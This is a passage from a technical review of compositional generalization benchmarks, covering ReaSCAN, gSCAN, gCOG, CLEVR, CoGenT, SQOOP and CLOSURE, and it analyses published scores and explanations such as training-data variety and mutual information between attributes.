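Split C2 looks like a clear failure of productivity. Training commands have at most two clauses, always joined by "and", as in "the red square that is in the same column as a green circle *and* in the same row as a blue cylinder". Both conditions apply to the red square. In C2, a second "that is" replaces "and", so the green circle must share a row with the blue cylinder.

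Sikarwar and colleagues argue that a model cannot learn this difference from the training data. "That is" always follows the first object in training, so the data don't show whether it refers to the nearest object or the first one. To a learner that knows no English, "and" and "that is" both add a condition on the first object. GroCoT seems to have learned this rule. When Sikarwar and colleagues replaced the second "that is" in the C2 commands with "and", GroCoT gave the same answer in 93% of cases.

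They then built a fairer split by adding 6,000 C2 commands to 100,000 ordinary training examples and testing the model on commands with one more level of nesting. The model scored 85.6%. The Transformers trained on COGS scored zero on deeper nesting, but they also had to produce longer answers as the nesting deepened. In ReaSCAN, a more deeply nested description still refers to a single object, and the route to it need not be any longer. Because the new split tests only one extra level, the result is evidence of some productivity but not of an ability to handle any depth.

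Knowledge of English can also resolve the ambiguity. Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *NeSyCoCo*, used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to translate each command into a short logical program. Small networks then scored how well each object fit concepts such as "blue", and the program combined the scores. This system chose the right object in 95.9% of C2 examples and 97.5% on average across the seven splits. Llama's pretraining text contained many relative clauses, so the result is not evidence that a model can learn them from ReaSCAN's training data. Kamali and colleagues tested only the choice of object, not navigation.

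### New combinations of actions

The remaining problem on gSCAN is producing actions in a new arrangement. The training set for split H has 68,700 examples with "pull" and 66,229 with "while spinning", which means turning left four times before each step. No training example requires four left turns followed by PULL.

More variety in the training data did not solve this by itself. *Type Diversity* and the extra-verb experiments on SCAN showed large gains from variety, but *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022) reports that a network still did not generalize systematically with up to 150 adverbs added to gSCAN's original four. Added data helped a network with separate modules for different parts of the task, as long as the data resembled the kind of generalization being tested.

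In *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) made more progress by giving the model worked examples. For each test command, one network proposes similar commands, such as pulling the same object in another manner or pushing it while spinning. An ordinary Transformer generates the actions for each of these in the same scene. A final Transformer reads up to 16 of the examples along with the original command and generates the actions for that command. During training, the researchers kept changing which symbol stood for which action, so the final Transformer had to rely on the examples.

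The score on H rose from 22% to 80%. It fell to 21% without the examples that contained the right verb and to 30% without those that contained the right adverb, so the model seems to combine the two. Training the ordinary Transformer further on the generated examples left its score at 22%.

The method did not help with the other hard splits, scoring 3% on D and 0% on G. Spilsbury and colleagues attribute this to the training data. If PUSH and PULL are swapped, the training examples of pushing while spinning look just like the answers in H, but the pattern for "cautiously" has almost no counterpart in the training data, however the symbols are swapped.

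### Attributing the errors

A zero on split D and a low score on C2 have different causes. Identifying them takes a further experiment beyond measuring exact match, and some of the methods used for this on gSCAN are better than others.

Ruis and colleagues found that the cell receiving the most attention was the correct target in 47% of the recurrent network's errors on split C. They took this as a failure to identify the target, but Sikarwar and colleagues point out that the network was attending to the right object in about half of its failures. Qiu and colleagues' check of the agent's final position is also ambiguous, because an agent can locate the target and still take a wrong turn. Pushing or pulling an object can also move the agent away from where the object stood. Supplying the target's location is a better test because it removes only one part of the task.

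This method still has difficulty with splits D, G and H. On D, the difficulty must lie in planning the route or writing it down. On G and H, it may instead lie in interpreting how the adverb applies to the verb.

Another approach is to use a reliable program for part of the task. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023), GPT-3 turned gSCAN's commands into logical facts, and a hand-written program planned the actions. This division made it easy to trace the reported errors to GPT-3, which put the adverb in the wrong format in 11 cases and left out the last word in six.

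Some robot tests from 2026 are designed to separate possible causes of failure. *RoboFollow* (2026) has one level that swaps the objects' positions but keeps the instruction, one that keeps the scene but recombines familiar parts of the instruction, and one that changes both. *Grounded World Model* (2026) uses new images and instructions but only 12 motions, all of which appear in training. A robot can therefore solve every test task with a motion from training, so new combinations of actions cannot cause a failure.

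A model can also identify the target without acting on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) studied robot policies that often kept targeting the original object after the instruction changed. The new target could still be recovered from the policies' internal vectors, but the instruction only weakly influenced their actions.

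## gCOG: answering questions with encoder-only models

On gSCAN, a wrong answer could come from finding the wrong object or from writing the wrong actions, and researchers needed further experiments to tell which. gCOG (Generic COG) removes the second possibility because the model, given a question and a grid of coloured letters, answers by choosing one label from a fixed list of 138. Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning* to test whether earlier results also hold for inputs other than language and for encoder-only models. Their small models did well on new pairings of a familiar operation and a familiar object, but none did better than chance on questions with a deeper structure than any in training.

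### The argument for another kind of test

Before gCOG, controlled tests of Transformers mostly used a single modality (kind of input), usually language, and mostly required the model to generate a sequence. The table sorts some of the tests described so far by these two features.

| | Generated answer | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | SCAN, CFQ, COGS | CFQ as a parsing task |
| Language and a scene | gSCAN, ReaSCAN | RefEx |

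The tests on the right were exceptions. Three other tests, COG, SQOOP and CLOSURE, also pair a question with an image and accept short answers, but Ito and colleagues point out that none includes questions of unlimited depth.

They add that generating an answer token by token introduces its own errors, citing *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) as evidence. Wang and Sennrich trained a Transformer to translate German medical texts into English and tested it on four other kinds of text, including subtitles and the Koran. About a third of these translations were hallucinations, meaning fluent English unrelated to the original, compared with 1% to 2% for medical texts. For example, the model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it".

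To see whether exposure bias contributed, they trained the model further on its own complete translations, scoring each one as a whole. In their better model, hallucinations in the other kinds of text fell from 33% to 26%. The quality of medical translations did not improve consistently.

They also compared the probabilities the original model gave to the words of a correct translation with those it gave to the words of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar kinds of text, these probabilities differed clearly only for the first few words, so if the model starts badly, its later predictions do little to steer it away from the wrong sentence.

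This supports a limited version of the premise. Exposure bias does more harm on unfamiliar inputs, which make up an out-of-distribution test. But about four fifths of the hallucinations remained after the extra training, and a change of subject brings new words as well as new combinations. On SCAN, Bastings and colleagues' recurrent networks did no better on long answers when they never received their earlier actions as input.

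Ito and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how far the earlier findings apply to other inputs and to encoder-only models. This conclusion would hold even if exposure bias explained none of the earlier failures, because results for one kind of input and answer are weak evidence about other kinds. They trained every model from scratch to control what data it had seen.

### From COG to gCOG

gCOG is a modified version of COG, which Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*. COG shows a model a series of images and asks questions such as "What is the color of the latest triangle?", so the model has to remember earlier images. It answers with a single word or by pointing to a place in the image.

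Yang and colleagues built 44 tasks from eight basic operators. They trained recurrent networks on 43 tasks and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each task. Accuracy on the left-out tasks averaged 85.4%, compared with 95.7% on trained tasks and 26.7% for chance. The 85.4% is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of ten networks for each task. Some tasks differ only in whether the question is about a colour or a shape, so a left-out task could closely resemble one in training.

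A COG question can contain at most one conditional (an "if ... then ... else ..."), which leaves little room to test productivity. gCOG allows any number of them. It also replaces the series of images with a single ten-by-ten grid, so the model no longer needs a memory. The grid contains letters in ten colours. The model receives it as 100 tokens, one per cell, and the token for an occupied cell gives the letter and its colour.

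gCOG has eight operators of its own:

| Operator | What it takes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exist | a colour and a letter | True or False |
| GetLocation | a colour and a letter | one of 100 cells |
| GetColor | a letter | one of 10 colours |
| GetShape | a colour | one of 26 letters |
| SumEven, SumOdd | a colour and a letter | True or False |
| ProductEven, ProductOdd | a colour and a letter | True or False |

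The last four check whether the sum or product of the object's two coordinates is even or odd. Together, the operators have 2 + 10 + 26 + 100 = 138 possible answers.

Ito and colleagues give "Does an orange 't' exist?" as an example of a question with one operator, which has a depth of 1. If the grid contains an orange "k", a green "t" and an orange "t", the answer is True. Without the orange "t", the answer would be False, even though the grid would still contain an orange object and a "t". A model therefore has to check whether the colour and the letter occur in the same cell.

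In their example of depth 3, the question is where the blue "z" is if the grid contains a pink "t", and otherwise which letter is green. The model first has to check for the pink "t". This grid contains one, so only the "then" branch matters. The blue "z" is in cell (8, 8), so the correct output is the label for that cell. Without the pink "t", the correct output would be the letter of the green object.

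The depth is 3 because the condition, the if-then-else and the pair of branches each count as one level. If a branch contains another conditional, the depth is 5, and a further conditional inside that one raises it to 7. The answer is a single label at every depth.

To build an example, a program first chooses the question and the path through its branches. It then works backwards from the answer, adding objects to the grid so that each operator on the path has exactly one correct answer.

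Ito and colleagues count 8 × 26 × 10 = 2,080 questions of depth 1 and 5,624,320,000 of depth 3. The larger figure follows from the smaller one. Five operators give a true-or-false answer and can serve as the condition, which makes 5 × 260 = 1,300 conditions, and each branch can be any of the 2,080 questions:

1,300 × 2,080 × 2,080 = 5,624,320,000

Their appendix implies lower totals. GetColor takes only a letter and GetShape only a colour, so they give 26 and 10 different questions, not 260 each. That leaves 6 × 260 + 26 + 10 = 1,596 questions of depth 1 and 1,300 × 1,596 × 1,596 = 3,311,380,800 of depth 3. The correction doesn't affect the scores. The models trained on at most 60 million examples, so they would have seen less than 2% of the questions of depth 3 even if every example had a different question.

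### Combining the question with the grid

Ito and colleagues compared six networks, which differ mainly in how and when they combine the question with the grid.

| Model | How it combines the question and the grid |
|---|---|
| RNN and GRU (two recurrent networks) | reads the question one token at a time, with the whole grid as an extra input at each step |
| Single-stream Transformer | puts both into one sequence and applies ordinary attention to all tokens |
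| Dual-stream Transformer | encodes each separately and adds the results together near the end |
| Cross-attention Transformer | encodes each separately, then uses the question to query the grid |
| Perceiver | uses a separate set of vectors to query first the question and then the grid |

The Perceiver is based on a design that Jaegle and colleagues published in 2021 for processing any kind of input.

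In ordinary attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens. In the cross-attention Transformer, the queries come from the question and the keys and values from the scene:

CrossAttention = softmax(Q_question K_sceneᵀ / √d) V_scene

In the earlier question about the orange "t", the question's token produces a query, and each of the 100 cells produces a key and a value. A trained network can give a large weight to the cell with the orange "t" and small weights to the others. It then adds the weighted sum of the values, which comes mostly from that cell, to the question's vector and uses the result to predict the label.

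A question of depth 1 takes two tokens, one for the operator with its object and one to mark the end. Cross-attention between these tokens and the 100 grid cells computes 2 × 100 = 200 weights. The single-stream Transformer computes 102 × 102 = 10,404 weights, most of them between grid cells. The dual-stream Transformer has no attention between question and grid, so it has to summarize the grid without any information about the question.

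These networks differ in their number of attention steps as well as in their use of cross-attention. In the main comparison, each encoder has a single layer with a single attention head, so information passes through one attention step in the single-stream Transformer, two in the cross-attention Transformer and more in the Perceiver. An advantage for the last two could come from the extra steps. Sikarwar and colleagues had already found with RefEx that a second attention layer can matter a great deal, at least for descriptions that relate two objects.

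### More distractors

Distractors are objects in the grid that the question does not ask about. Ito and colleagues trained the models on questions of depth 1 with one to five distractors and tested them with 10, 20, 30 or 40. This is an out-of-distribution test, but it measures neither systematicity nor productivity, because the questions stay the same and only the grid becomes more crowded. The input always has 100 cells, so its length does not change.

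All six models did well on new grids with familiar numbers of distractors. With more distractors, only the cross-attention Transformer and the Perceiver remained excellent. The GRU and the other two Transformers were still partly successful with 10 distractors, but their scores dropped markedly between 10 and 20.

To investigate why some models scored higher, Ito and colleagues used 800 examples with 40 to 50 distractors to compare the similarities between grids with the similarities between the networks' internal vectors just before the output. The two patterns matched best in the models with cross-attention and worst in the recurrent networks. The better models therefore seem to have kept more information about the grid, though this does not show that keeping it caused their higher scores.

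Models may also have been able to do well in training by using a shortcut. Six of the eight operators identify an object by colour and letter, but in a sparse grid the letter is usually enough. Suppose a model ignores colour and picks at random among the objects with the right letter, and the distractors are drawn at random from the other 259 colour-letter combinations. The model would find the right object about 95% of the time with one to five distractors, 84% with 10, 72% with 20 and 54% with 40.

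All six models exceeded 94% on the training set, which does not rule out this shortcut. Some of the drop on crowded grids may therefore come from a failure to combine colour and letter rather than from the number of objects itself. Wu, Ong and colleagues had made a similar criticism of gSCAN.

### New combinations

The simpler of two tests of systematicity uses questions of depth 1. Each object appears with some operators in training and with others in the test. For example, a model may train on "Does a blue 'a' exist?" and "Get the location of the red 'b'", and then be tested on "Does a red 'b' exist?" Only the pairing of the red "b" with the operator is new. The object also fills the same slot in the training and test questions, so a high score is evidence of weak systematicity in Hadley's sense.

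Every model scored above 78% on the new pairings, and the two with cross-attention scored above 97%. Ito and colleagues put chance at 33.1%, based on how often each answer occurs in training. A model would get the same score by reading the operator, ignoring the grid and guessing among answers of the right kind. If the eight operators are equally common, five of them have two possible answers, and the others have 10, 26 and 100:

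5/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/10 + 1/8 × 1/26 + 1/8 × 1/100 ≈ 33.1%

A model that always answered "True" would score about 31%. The weakest models scored far above that, so they must have learned to use the grid for many of the new pairings.

For the harder test, Ito and colleagues trained the models on questions of depth 1 and some questions of depth 3, then tested them on new combinations of operators at depth 3. All models scored above 98% on the training set. The Perceiver scored 75.4% on the in-distribution test and 65.7% on the new combinations. The next best scores were the cross-attention Transformer's 59.2% on the in-distribution test and the RNN's 54.1% on the new combinations.

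These scores are well above chance (33%), but a model can beat chance on a two-branch question without reliably choosing the right branch. A model that answers every single-operator question correctly but picks a branch at random would pick the right one half the time. When it picked the wrong one, its answer would still be correct in about a fifth of cases, mostly because both branches have the same true-or-false answer. If branches and operators are equally common, this model would score about 60%, and only the Perceiver scored higher.

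The low in-distribution scores also make it hard to measure systematicity. The Perceiver lost more than 22 points between the training set and the in-distribution test, and only another 10 on the new combinations. Most of its errors therefore do not depend on the combination being new. The models seem to have memorized much of the training set instead of learning a reliable way to evaluate a conditional.

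Adding layers reduced this problem. In further experiments, Ito and colleagues varied the single-stream Transformer from one to four layers and from one to eight attention heads per layer. More layers raised its scores on crowded grids and on both tests of systematicity, including the in-distribution part at depth 3. More heads helped less. The largest version did very well on new combinations and with more distractors, even though it trained on about a quarter as many examples as the models in the main comparison.

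A network therefore doesn't need a separate cross-attention step if it has enough layers of ordinary attention over the question and the grid together. Sikarwar and colleagues found much the same on ReaSCAN.

### Deeper questions

To test productivity, Ito and colleagues trained the models on questions of depth 1 and 3 and tested them on depths 5 and 7. All the models learned the training set, but none scored above chance at either new depth. Models trained only on depth 1 also did poorly on depth 3 and beyond. Adding layers or heads made no difference, nor did using relative positional encodings, which had helped on SCAN's length split.

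The answer is one label at every depth, so errors in writing a long answer cannot explain this failure. This gCOG result is the most relevant to the debate about sequence-to-sequence tests, because it shows that a Transformer can fail completely on deeper structures without having to generate a sequence.

Ito and colleagues suggest that new combinations only require a model to swap parts within a familiar structure, while greater depth requires it to build a new one. They know of no mechanism in modern Transformers that would allow this, and they see the result as a sign of fundamental limitations in existing architectures.

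Other results weigh against such a general conclusion. When its training data included some nested descriptions, a Transformer handled most ReaSCAN descriptions with one more level of nesting than it had seen in training. The Edge Transformer handled much longer chains of family relations than it had trained on.

gCOG's training data may be too limited for this test. A question reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, and the training set never contains a conditional inside another conditional. The model thus has no example of how to tell which tokens belong to the inner one. ReaSCAN's original depth split had a similar flaw. Training on depths 1, 3 and 5 and testing on depth 7 would be a fairer test, but Ito and colleagues do not report one.

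The scores are also lower than they would be if the models had only misread the structure. A question of depth 5 ends in three or four possible branches, and a model that picked one at random and answered it correctly would score between 40% and 46%, on the same assumptions as before. The models instead scored at or below chance, which suggests that they could no longer answer even the individual questions once the instruction was longer than any in training. If so, the cause may be the length of the instruction more than its depth. One way to check would be to pad a question of depth 3 with irrelevant tokens.

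### Symbols and pixels

gCOG is multimodal only in a limited sense. The model receives the colour and letter of each object as separate values and does not have to recognize anything in a picture. The question, too, lists the operator, colour and letter separately. Much of the work of finding the parts is done before training begins, and the model only has to combine them. The software can also present the grid as pixels and the question in English, but all the reported scores use the symbolic version.

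Ito and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a model that fails with simple symbols is unlikely to succeed with real images. *COGITAO* (2025), a later visual reasoning test, makes a similar argument. In its experiments, models did well on in-distribution tasks but failed badly on tasks that required new combinations.

The argument gives a reason to expect the failures at depth 5 to persist with images, but no reason to expect the 97% on new pairings to hold. A model that combines symbols correctly may still fail to extract the right symbols from a picture.

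In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained image models on realistic computer-generated images and tested them on unseen combinations of concepts, such as a penguin in a desert when all the penguins in training were in snow. Encoders trained from scratch generally did poorly on the new combinations, and improving them took larger-scale pretraining. Encoder-only models can therefore fail on new combinations even when they do not have to write an answer.

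Methods that first learn to produce images could do significantly better without additional data. Such a method learns a decoder that turns a description into an image, then searches for the description that best reproduces the image it has to interpret. This kind of generation differs from writing an answer token by token.

Brady and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In the simplest case, an image is the sum of separate contributions from each concept. A designer can build this rule into a decoder, and it will also hold for new combinations. The corresponding rule for an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible images, including images of combinations missing from the training data, so a designer cannot impose it in the same way. gCOG avoids this difficulty because its symbols already separate an object's colour from its letter.

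### Changing one thing at a time

gCOG differs from SCAN in both the input and the form of the answer. If a model does better on gCOG, the improvement could come from either, or from the many other differences between the two tasks. A direct comparison would keep gCOG's questions and grids and train a second group of models to write the answers as sequences, for instance by giving a location as two separate numbers. Ito and colleagues did not include such models. The CFQ experiments that compared labelling with query writing come closer to a controlled comparison, although the two answers there also differ in content.

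The scores are from 2024 and from very small networks, with at most four Transformer layers. Each network took less than three days to train on one GPU of a type that was already old. The scores are weak evidence of how current large models would do on the same questions, and there seem to be no published gCOG scores for newer or larger models.

Two of gCOG's designers, Takuya Ito and Murray Campbell, have since proposed a test with other colleagues at IBM that uses algebraic expressions instead of grids. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito et al., 2024) treats each expression as a circuit in which numbers and variables pass through additions and multiplications. A circuit's size is its number of connections, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

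A test of systematicity keeps size and depth the same and changes the numbers or operations, while a test of productivity increases size or depth. The proposal's criticism of compound divergence is that it reduces such differences to a single number. Varying size and depth separately could also help explain the failure on gCOG, where deeper questions are always longer.

Algebra also allows different kinds of answer about the same expressions. A model could give a single label for whether (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 3x + 2, or it could write out the expansion. Comparing the two would be a better test of the effect of generating an answer than comparing gCOG with SCAN, although checking an expansion may be easier than finding one.

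## CLEVR: questions about rendered scenes

gCOG gives a model the colour and letter of each object as separate symbols. In CLEVR and the tests built on it, the model has to find such properties in a picture, though the answer is usually still a single word or number. Models that write no answer sequence also fail here on new combinations. In the clearest case, an encoder-only Transformer identified shapes almost perfectly on an in-distribution test, but got fewer than 1% right when shape and colour formed a withheld pair. Training on more colours raised that score to 90%.

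### CLEVR and CoGenT

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 rendered images of simple scenes with three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of eight colours, two sizes and two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber). A program generated nearly a million questions about the scenes, such as "What color is the thing right of the red sphere?" Every question comes with the steps that lead to its answer, so researchers can tell which skills it should require.

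Some CLEVR questions can be answered in fewer steps than they contain. If every cube in a scene is brown, a model can answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" without finding the cylinder. Error rates rose with the number of steps a question required, not the number it contained. The ReaSCAN paper later criticized gSCAN's commands for similar redundancy.

CoGenT, a second version of CLEVR, tests new combinations of shape and colour. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both. When asked for the colour of a cube or cylinder, the best model, a recurrent network with attention to parts of the image, fell from 85% to 51% accuracy, but it did about as well as before on spheres. When asked for the material of a cube or cylinder, it fell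 only from 90% to 81%.

### SQOOP

CoGenT has only one training palette, so it cannot show how many combinations a model needs to see. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) varied this number in SQOOP. Each SQOOP image contains five letters or digits, and a yes-or-no question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 objects and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

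In the hardest version, each first object appears in training questions with only one second object. "A" might appear only with "B", so a model could ignore the second word and still answer every training question. Easier versions pair each first object with up to 18 second objects, and a control version pairs it with all 35. The training set always contains a million examples, so versions with fewer pairings have more images per question.

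Two general-purpose networks, FiLM and MAC, had error rates below 1% in the control version. With one partner per object, FiLM got 34.7% of the test questions wrong and MAC got 13.7% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. MAC's figure is an average over 15 runs that varied widely. Three of them had an error rate of about 0.5%, and in these the network had learned to attend to the two object words in separate steps.

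A modular network solved even the hardest version. It processed each of the two object words in its own module and combined the results in a third. But Bahdanau and colleagues had set this layout by hand, and modules connected in a chain did not solve the hardest version.

### CLOSURE

By 2019, several models had scored 97% to 99% on CLEVR. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) keeps CLEVR's images but recombines phrases from its questions. CLEVR uses phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" in only a few kinds of question. CLOSURE puts them in seven new contexts, most of which CLEVR fills only with descriptions of position. One new question is how many objects are either cubes or cylinders of the same size as the red object.

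The table compares three approaches. MAC outputs a label directly. NS-VQA translates the question into a program and runs it on a list of the objects in the scene. Vector-NMN follows such a program to build a network out of modules, and in this comparison it received the correct program.

| Where the "same ... as" phrase appears | MAC | NS-VQA | Vector-NMN, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| around a description of position | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
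| inside a description of position | 76.8% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| in a comparison of two objects | 65.3% | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| in a comparison that also mentions position | 66.2% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| after "or" | 75.2% | 69.5% | 91.5% |
| after "or", with a description of position | 70.4% | 50.4% | 88.6% |
| after "and", with a description of position | 63.7% | 33.3% | 86.3% |

In six of the seven families, MAC's accuracy was 15% to 35% lower than on the most similar CLEVR questions. Near-perfect scores on CLEVR therefore did not guarantee that a model could use a familiar phrase in a new place.

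Many of the other errors came from writing the program, which is a sequence-to-sequence task. Vector-NMN's score on the "and" questions fell from 86.3% to 32.5% when it had to use programs from a learned translator. But MAC writes no program and still did badly, especially on comparisons, which NS-VQA handled well. Avoiding program generation therefore changed which questions were difficult but did not make the model systematic.

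### Filling in masked attributes

None of the models in these three studies was a Transformer. Del Río, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, built on CoGenT to test one. Their encoder-only model reads an image, cut into 196 patches, and a text that describes every object in it. A typical description is "small #00ff80 rubber cube", where the code stands for a shade of green. Training masks 15% of the text at random, and the model fills in the gaps from the image and the remaining text, choosing a label for each gap much as BERT does.

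The training data omit some pairs of shape and colour. With eight colours, the results were:

| Masked attribute | In-distribution test | Withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| Colour | 94.1% | 50.5% |
| Material | 96.9% | 87.8% |
| Size | 98.0% | 91.2% |

Accuracy on shape fell by 99 points. The average over all four attributes would still be about 58% on withheld pairs, which would hide the failure.

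Guessing among the three shapes would be right 33% of the time. A trained model can do much worse if its training data follow CoGenT's pattern, in which red objects are cylinders or spheres and blue ones are cubes or spheres. The model can learn to answer "sphere" for round objects and otherwise use the colour, answering "cylinder" for red and "cube" for blue. The text usually states the colour, so the model never has to learn to tell cubes from cylinders in the image. This rule is right for every training object but wrong for every red cube. A score near zero is therefore evidence that the model learned a reliable but wrong rule, whereas a score near 33% would suggest that it had learned nothing useful about shape.

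### More colours instead of more images

More data of the same kind did not correct the rule. With eight colours, accuracy on the shape of withheld pairs was 2.1% when del Río and colleagues used an eighth of the training data and 0.6% when they used all of it. Adding colours had a much larger effect:

| Colours in training | Shape, in-distribution | Shape, withheld pairs | Colour, in-distribution | Colour, withheld pairs |
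|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 50.5% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% | 91.7% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% | 88.1% | 77.9% |

Shape accuracy rose by 89 points, mostly between 27 and 125 colours. With 216 colours, the model reached 81.0% using a quarter of the training data. Colour accuracy on withheld pairs also rose, even though the model had to choose among 27 times as many colours.

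Results from Del Río and colleagues do not support the explanation that the model generalizes with 216 colours because there are too many pairs to memorize. If that were the reason, a much smaller model should be unable to memorize the pairs even with only eight colours, and a larger one should go back to memorizing with 216. But with eight colours, a model whose vectors were an eighth of the usual length scored 0.0% on the shape of withheld pairs. With 216, doubling the length raised the score from 90.0% to 93.5%.

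The larger palettes may also make the test easier because their colours are more alike. The colours are evenly spaced mixtures of red, green and blue, so in a palette of 216, many are close to one another. A cube in a withheld shade may look almost the same as a training cube in a neighbouring shade. Some of the gain could then come from this similarity rather than from the model learning to treat shape and colour separately. Withholding a whole region of colours for cubes would help to distinguish these explanations.

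Other work supports the importance of variety. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* describes a similar result with CLEVR colours as a visual parallel to adding verbs to SCAN, and *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that variety matters more than the amount of data in image recognition. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) extends the finding to image generators, which got both colour and shape right on every withheld combination when training covered 75% of the combinations.

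### Burstiness and shifted hues

Del Río and colleagues tried two other changes to the training data. The first, burstiness, limits the number of different colours within an image while keeping the full palette across the training set. The second, latent intervention, changes an underlying property of the scene at random, in this case by shifting the hue of the colours. Both helped most with 64 colours:

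| Training data with 64 colours | Shape, withheld pairs | Colour, withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| Limited colours, with probability 0.5 per image | 60.5% | 73.8% |
| Limited colours in every image | 63.3% | 58.7% |
| Largest shift in hue | 63.8% | 68.6% |

The gains of about 15 points depended on the number of colours in the palette. With eight or 27 colours, no version of either method raised shape accuracy above 5%. With 216 colours, there was little room for improvement, and the best versions added about two points.

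Limiting the colours in every image made the model worse at predicting colour, by 14 points on withheld pairs with 64 colours and by 21 points with 216. Del Río and colleagues attribute this to the colour task becoming easier to memorize. If a training image has only a few colours, a masked colour probably appears elsewhere in the text, so the model can often guess it from the text alone. Limiting the colours in only about half of the images avoided this drop and kept most of the gain in predicting shape.

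### Mutual information between attributes

A rule such as "red means cylinder" works only if colour carries information about shape. Mutual information measures how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about another. For attributes X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is in bits. Normalized mutual information (NMI) puts this on a scale from 0 to 1. One common version divides by the average uncertainty, or entropy, of the two attributes:

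NMI = 2 I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The NMI is 0 when the attributes are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The table shows four small training sets in which half the objects are cubes, half are cylinders, and all colours are equally common.

| Colours | Mutual information | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| 4, all on both shapes | 0 bits | 0 |
| 4: one only on cubes, one only on cylinders, two on both | 0.5 bits | 0.33 |
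| 4: two only on cubes, two only on cylinders | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 8: four only on cubes, four only on cylinders | 1 bit | 0.50 |

In the third row, colour always determines shape. Shape has an entropy of 1 bit and colour 2 bits, so the NMI is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67.

Del Río and colleagues found that lower NMI between attributes in the training data strongly predicts higher accuracy on withheld pairs. NMI can also describe SQOOP. If each object has one partner and no two objects share a partner, the NMI between the first and second object is 1. With 18 partners per object, spread evenly, it is about 0.19.

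But NMI can fall without the shortcut becoming less reliable. In the last row of the table, the colour still reveals the shape, and the NMI is lower than in the third row only because there are more colours. For the same reason, CoGenT's training pattern has an NMI of about 0.29 with eight colours but would have an NMI of 0.14 with 216. Low NMI also cannot fully explain better generalization, since del Río and colleagues found that more varied data improved generalization even at the same NMI.

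### Parallel representations

Del Río and colleagues propose that a lower NMI helps by making the model's internal vectors more parallel. Suppose that a certain change to the vector for a blue cylinder turns it into the vector for a blue cube. If the same change works for every colour, then

red cube ≈ red cylinder + (blue cube − blue cylinder)

The model can represent a red cube correctly without having seen one if the change from cylinder to cube is the same for every colour. Otherwise, what it has learned about blue objects helps little with red ones.

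Trained models in which these changes were more parallel tended to have higher shape accuracy on withheld pairs (correlation 0.73). This fits the proposal but doesn't establish that parallel vectors cause the higher accuracy. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes the stronger theoretical claim that a model can generalize perfectly only if each of its vectors is a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. In such a model, the change from cylinder to cube would be exactly the same for every colour.

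### Adding simple questions

In *D3*, Rahimi, D'Amario and colleagues (2023) studied variety in the questions. In their main training set, "how many" questions mention only colour, size, "left" and "in front", while questions about whether something exists mention only material, shape, "right" and "behind". The test mixes the two groups. Each training question involves two spatial relations, so one could ask whether there is a metal thing behind the sphere to the right of the cylinder.

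They then replaced 30% of the training questions with simpler ones, which have one spatial relation and use all the attributes with both types of question. A Transformer in the style of GPT-2, trained from scratch with a pretrained image encoder, scored as follows:

| Test questions | Original training set | With simpler questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two relations, new combinations | 23.7% | 59.7% |
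| Three relations, familiar combinations | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Three relations, new combinations | 20.6% | 44.6% |

The errors resemble the mistakes about shape. For about 48% of the questions, MAC trained on the original set gave the wrong kind of answer, such as "no" to a "how many" question. It seems to have inferred the type of question from the attributes instead of from words like "how many". Training with the simpler questions reduced the share of such answers to 9%.

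However, these questions contain the pairings that the original training set lacked. A model that has learned to count metal objects in a short question only has to do the same in a longer one. When Rahimi and colleagues added short questions with only the original pairings, accuracy on new combinations barely changed. The experiment is good evidence that simple, easily produced examples can fill gaps in a training set, but weak evidence that variety helps with pairings a model has never seen. The test images also came from CoGenT's swapped condition, so the scores partly reflect new combinations of shape and colour.

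### Seeing and recombining

A model can fail on a picture of a red cube because it does not recognize the cube, or because it recognizes both properties but cannot use them in combination. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by giving one Transformer the true properties of each object instead of an image.

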